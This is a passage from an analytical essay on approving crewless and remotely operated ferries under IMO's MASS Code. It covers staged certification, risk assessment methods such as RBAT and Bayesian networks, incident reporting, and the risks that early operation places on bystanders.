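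Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The assessment at each step is based on the concept of operations, and the applicant revises the documents as the design develops. The required documents include a register of actions and an "approval basis", which IMO expects to change significantly during the process.

During the testing step, a government can issue provisional certificates that let a ship begin operating. The applicant must first have tested the individual systems and had any simulation results accepted. Simulation can supplement a full-scale test but should not replace it. The certificate specifies a period and an area, and the ship needs protection beyond what the final design will have, such as a different mode of operation, which could mean keeping a crew on board. These provisions correspond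 closely to the early rows of the table above, although the Code sets no minimum number of hours, voyages or answered calls.

It requires the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" but sets no numerical risk limit. The applicant and the government agree on criteria for judging whether a vessel meets that level. This avoids false precision but lets two governments demand quite different evidence for the same vessel.

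The rules on who takes part are only slightly firmer. People with relevant expertise should carry out the risk assessment, as the government requires. Remote operators should actively help validate the system in realistic scenarios before it gets its certificates. A project like milliAmpere2 could follow this second rule only once remote operators existed.

The passage on changes during operation is the most useful for a register of assumptions. If the initial assumptions or equipment change in a way that alters the concept of operations, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. IMO gives the example of a control centre approved for one ship, whose assumptions may need review if a second ship is added, for the reason shown in the calculation of late answers.

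However, the provision applies only when something has changed. The equipment and the concept of operations may stay the same even if an assumption was false from the beginning or operators slowly get used to dismissing an alarm. The Code also calls for annual surveys that include the operational records. These might reveal the problem, but an inspector would have to know what to look for, which a list of signposts would show.

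### Counting safeguards when frequencies are missing

The Code leaves the choice of risk assessment method open and refers to several, including STPA and EMSA's Risk Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). EMSA commissioned RBAT under a framework contract from 2020, and a draft submission in the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023) put the tool forward to the IMO.

In RBAT, analysts judge how severe the worst outcome of a failure could be and how effectively independent safeguards would stop the failure from getting that far. They do not have to estimate how often the failure will happen. This makes the method usable where frequencies are missing, and it suits software in particular. IMO follows a similar principle in the Code, where the number of independent layers of protection should be proportional to the risk.

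With this method, the difficult judgement becomes whether the safeguards are independent. Suppose that a ferry's cameras miss a kayak in fog and that the team counts the shore operator as the next safeguard. Øie and colleagues point out that a remote operator depends largely on the same data as the control system, so fog that hides the kayak from the software probably hides it from the operator too. The worksheet would list two safeguards where there is really only one. Under the Code, an assessment should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. This is the right question, but the team still has to think of the events. Experts are probably better at tracing which safeguards share a camera than at estimating how often a camera will fail to show a kayak, so RBAT at least relies on something they may know.

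Car regulators faced the same lack of data earlier. The first binding United Nations rule on automated driving, Regulation No. 157 of 2020, allowed a car to steer itself on motorway-type roads at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over. In 2022, the countries involved raised the limit to 130. Hardly any cars with an approved system were in private hands by then, so the increase can't have been based on a long record at the lower speed, and a narrow limit does little good if it is relaxed before anyone has learned much from cars operating under it.

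### Risk models that run during the voyage

Some researchers want to update the risk assessment continuously instead of waiting for a survey or a new ship. In *Qualitative Risk Assessment Methodology for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the Korean Register's team asks whether an assessment made for approval is enough to guarantee safety in operation. They propose a second process that starts from the approval assessment and continues while the ship operates.

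In the design phase, analysts describe the ship's functions in a diagram that software can turn into fault trees. During a voyage, the software would feed current data into these trees, such as equipment condition, traffic density and weather. It would then calculate the present risk and show it to the person or autonomous system in control. If the risk rises, the software would look for the subsystem responsible, calculate how much each possible measure would reduce the risk, and present the options for comparison. The 2025 article describes this operational part only as a concept and notes that it depends on real-time data.

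In 2020, Ingrid Utne and her colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed a related approach that builds a Bayesian network from the results of an STPA. The network can run on board and help the ship's control system decide, for example, whether to slow down or hand over control to a person.

Such models still depend heavily on experts, who decide which factors belong in the network and which arrows connect them, and usually supply many of the probabilities. If a late response depends on five factors, such as workload and time of day, and each has three levels, the probability table for that event has 3^5 = 243 rows, and no ferry trial will produce useful data for most of them.

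Calling a risk figure "updated" can therefore be misleading. When a sensor reports strong wind and heavy traffic, the model looks up the row for those conditions in its probability table. If an expert guessed years ago that the chance of a late response in that row is 1%, the ferry's new risk figure still depends on that guess, because the sensor data determine which row the model uses but don't test whether its probabilities are right.

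The company can also use the results of operation to correct the table. Suppose that the expert's 1% carries the weight of 100 imaginary calls with one late answer, and that the centre then records 180 real calls in those conditions with nine late answers. The combined estimate is

(1 + 9) / (100 + 180) ≈ 3.6%

This updating works because late answers are common enough to count. Drownings that follow a late answer are too rare for that, so the model's estimate of their probability will remain the experts' figure indefinitely.

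A live display adds a hazard because an operator who sees a steady green indicator may stop watching the canal, although the indicator can't respond to a danger that nobody put into the network. If the control system uses the figure to set the ferry's speed, a wrong guess in the table can make the ferry go at the wrong speed without a human checking the decision. On an early ferry, it would be wiser to use such a model as a reason for more caution, and never for relaxing a limit.

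### Reporting incidents before there is a database

One ferry produces few of the counts needed to correct a model or trip a signpost. Suppose a fault in the berthing software appears on average once in ten ferry-years. If ten companies each ran one ferry, each would see the fault about once a decade and take it for an isolated event. If they pooled their reports, they would see it about once a year and could recognise the pattern before the fault occurred at a crowded landing stage.

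A well-known model is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near-accidents, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA's involvement matters because it has no power to punish the people who report. A shore operator who fell asleep for two minutes has a similar reason to keep quiet, and the lapse may leave no trace if no ferry called during that time.

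For a new system, a report of an assumption that failed harmlessly is often more valuable than an ordinary accident report, which starts with damage or injury. Such a report might describe two calls that overlapped on a calm evening, or a passenger who pressed the emergency button to ask about the fare. The operator on milliAmpere2 had no way to file one.

Reports can't be turned into rates unless companies also publish their hours, voyages and calls. Twelve late answers are 12% of 100 calls but only 0.12% of 10,000. The IIHS researchers had a crash rate only for Waymo because such figures were lacking for the other companies. Companies also tend to report what their systems can detect, so a near miss with a swimmer the ferry didn't detect will not be logged.

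Under the Code, systems should record enough data to reconstruct the ship's operation, including remote operation and automated decisions, and companies should make the data available to the government and accident investigators on request. Companies have to store the data for at least 30 days, which is long enough to investigate a collision but too short to trace a habit that takes a year to form. If an operator has gradually stopped checking alarms by autumn, the recordings of how they behaved in spring may be gone. Data released only on request also don't help other companies that use the same software.

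IMO has a chance to improve on this before the rules become binding. According to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*, the committee drafted a framework in May for an "experience-building phase" and will take it further at its next session. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, describes the purpose as gathering operational data before the final rules. The timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* has four dates:

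- December 2026: a working group resumes work on the framework.
- 2028: work on the mandatory code, drawing on the results.
- 1 July 2030: the latest expected date for its adoption.
- 1 January 2032: entry into force.

If the framework is ready early in 2027, governments will have a year or two of experience when they start drafting the mandatory code. Cyprus Mail reports that few commercial ships are fully crewless or remotely operated, and so few ships over so short a period can't provide enough data to estimate an accident rate. Governments could still identify many assumptions that failed, provided they ask companies for near misses and exposure figures in a common format and share them. If they collect only accident reports, they may end up with very few, which someone could mistake for evidence of safety.

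### Learning at the public's expense

Critics of staged approval can fairly say that it turns a public service into an experiment. Engineers learned a great deal from airliner crashes, but the people on board had not volunteered to be part of that. A ferry passenger can at least read a notice and take the bridge instead, but someone in a rented kayak nearby has no such choice.

The Code's provision defining the purpose of the risk assessment lists persons on board, the environment and the safety of the ship itself, but not people on other vessels. Other provisions do protect them, for example by requiring a ship in a fallback state to avoid harm to human life and other ships. An assessor who took the list literally could still leave people on other vessels, such as kayakers, out of the analysis.

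Supporters of early use reply that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in 2017 that introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would probably save more people than waiting for near-perfect ones. This argument depends on the fact that human drivers kill many people. Crewed canal ferries kill very few, so a crewless ferry can prevent little harm. Its main benefits are lower costs and more frequent crossings. These benefits matter, especially where no company would pay for a crew, but they justify less risk to bystanders than saving lives would.

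The better defence of staging is that it keeps exposure small while the pessimists might still be right. Suppose that one expert expects a fatal accident every 3,000 ferry-years and another expects one every million. If the pessimist is right, a single ferry has a chance of about one in 3,000 of killing someone in its first year. A hundred ferries running for ten years would have a chance of

1 − e^(−1,000/3,000) ≈ 28%

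An authority that approves one ferry accepts only a small risk even if the more pessimistic estimate is right, but approving the whole fleet based on the optimistic expert's estimate exposes it to a large risk if that expert is wrong.

The weak point of the defence is that, on the same numbers, a year without a death is almost no evidence of which expert is right. An authority that allows expansion because "nothing has happened" is therefore exposing more people without having learned what it needed to know. It has to base expansion on late answers, missed objects, lost connections and rescue drills, which the ferry can produce in quantity without hurting anyone. Some hazards give no such warnings, such as a fire that spreads before anyone can reach the ferry. Expanding in stages will not reveal these hazards safely, so the designers have to limit the harm in advance with sprinklers, life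 jackets and a rescue boat that can arrive in time.

No safety measure completely solves the problem of consent. An authority can publish the register of assumptions, announce each change of stage, require the company to insure people outside the ferry, and give canal users a way to report what they see. Kayakers would know what they are sharing the water with, and their reports would cover near misses that the ferry failed to detect.
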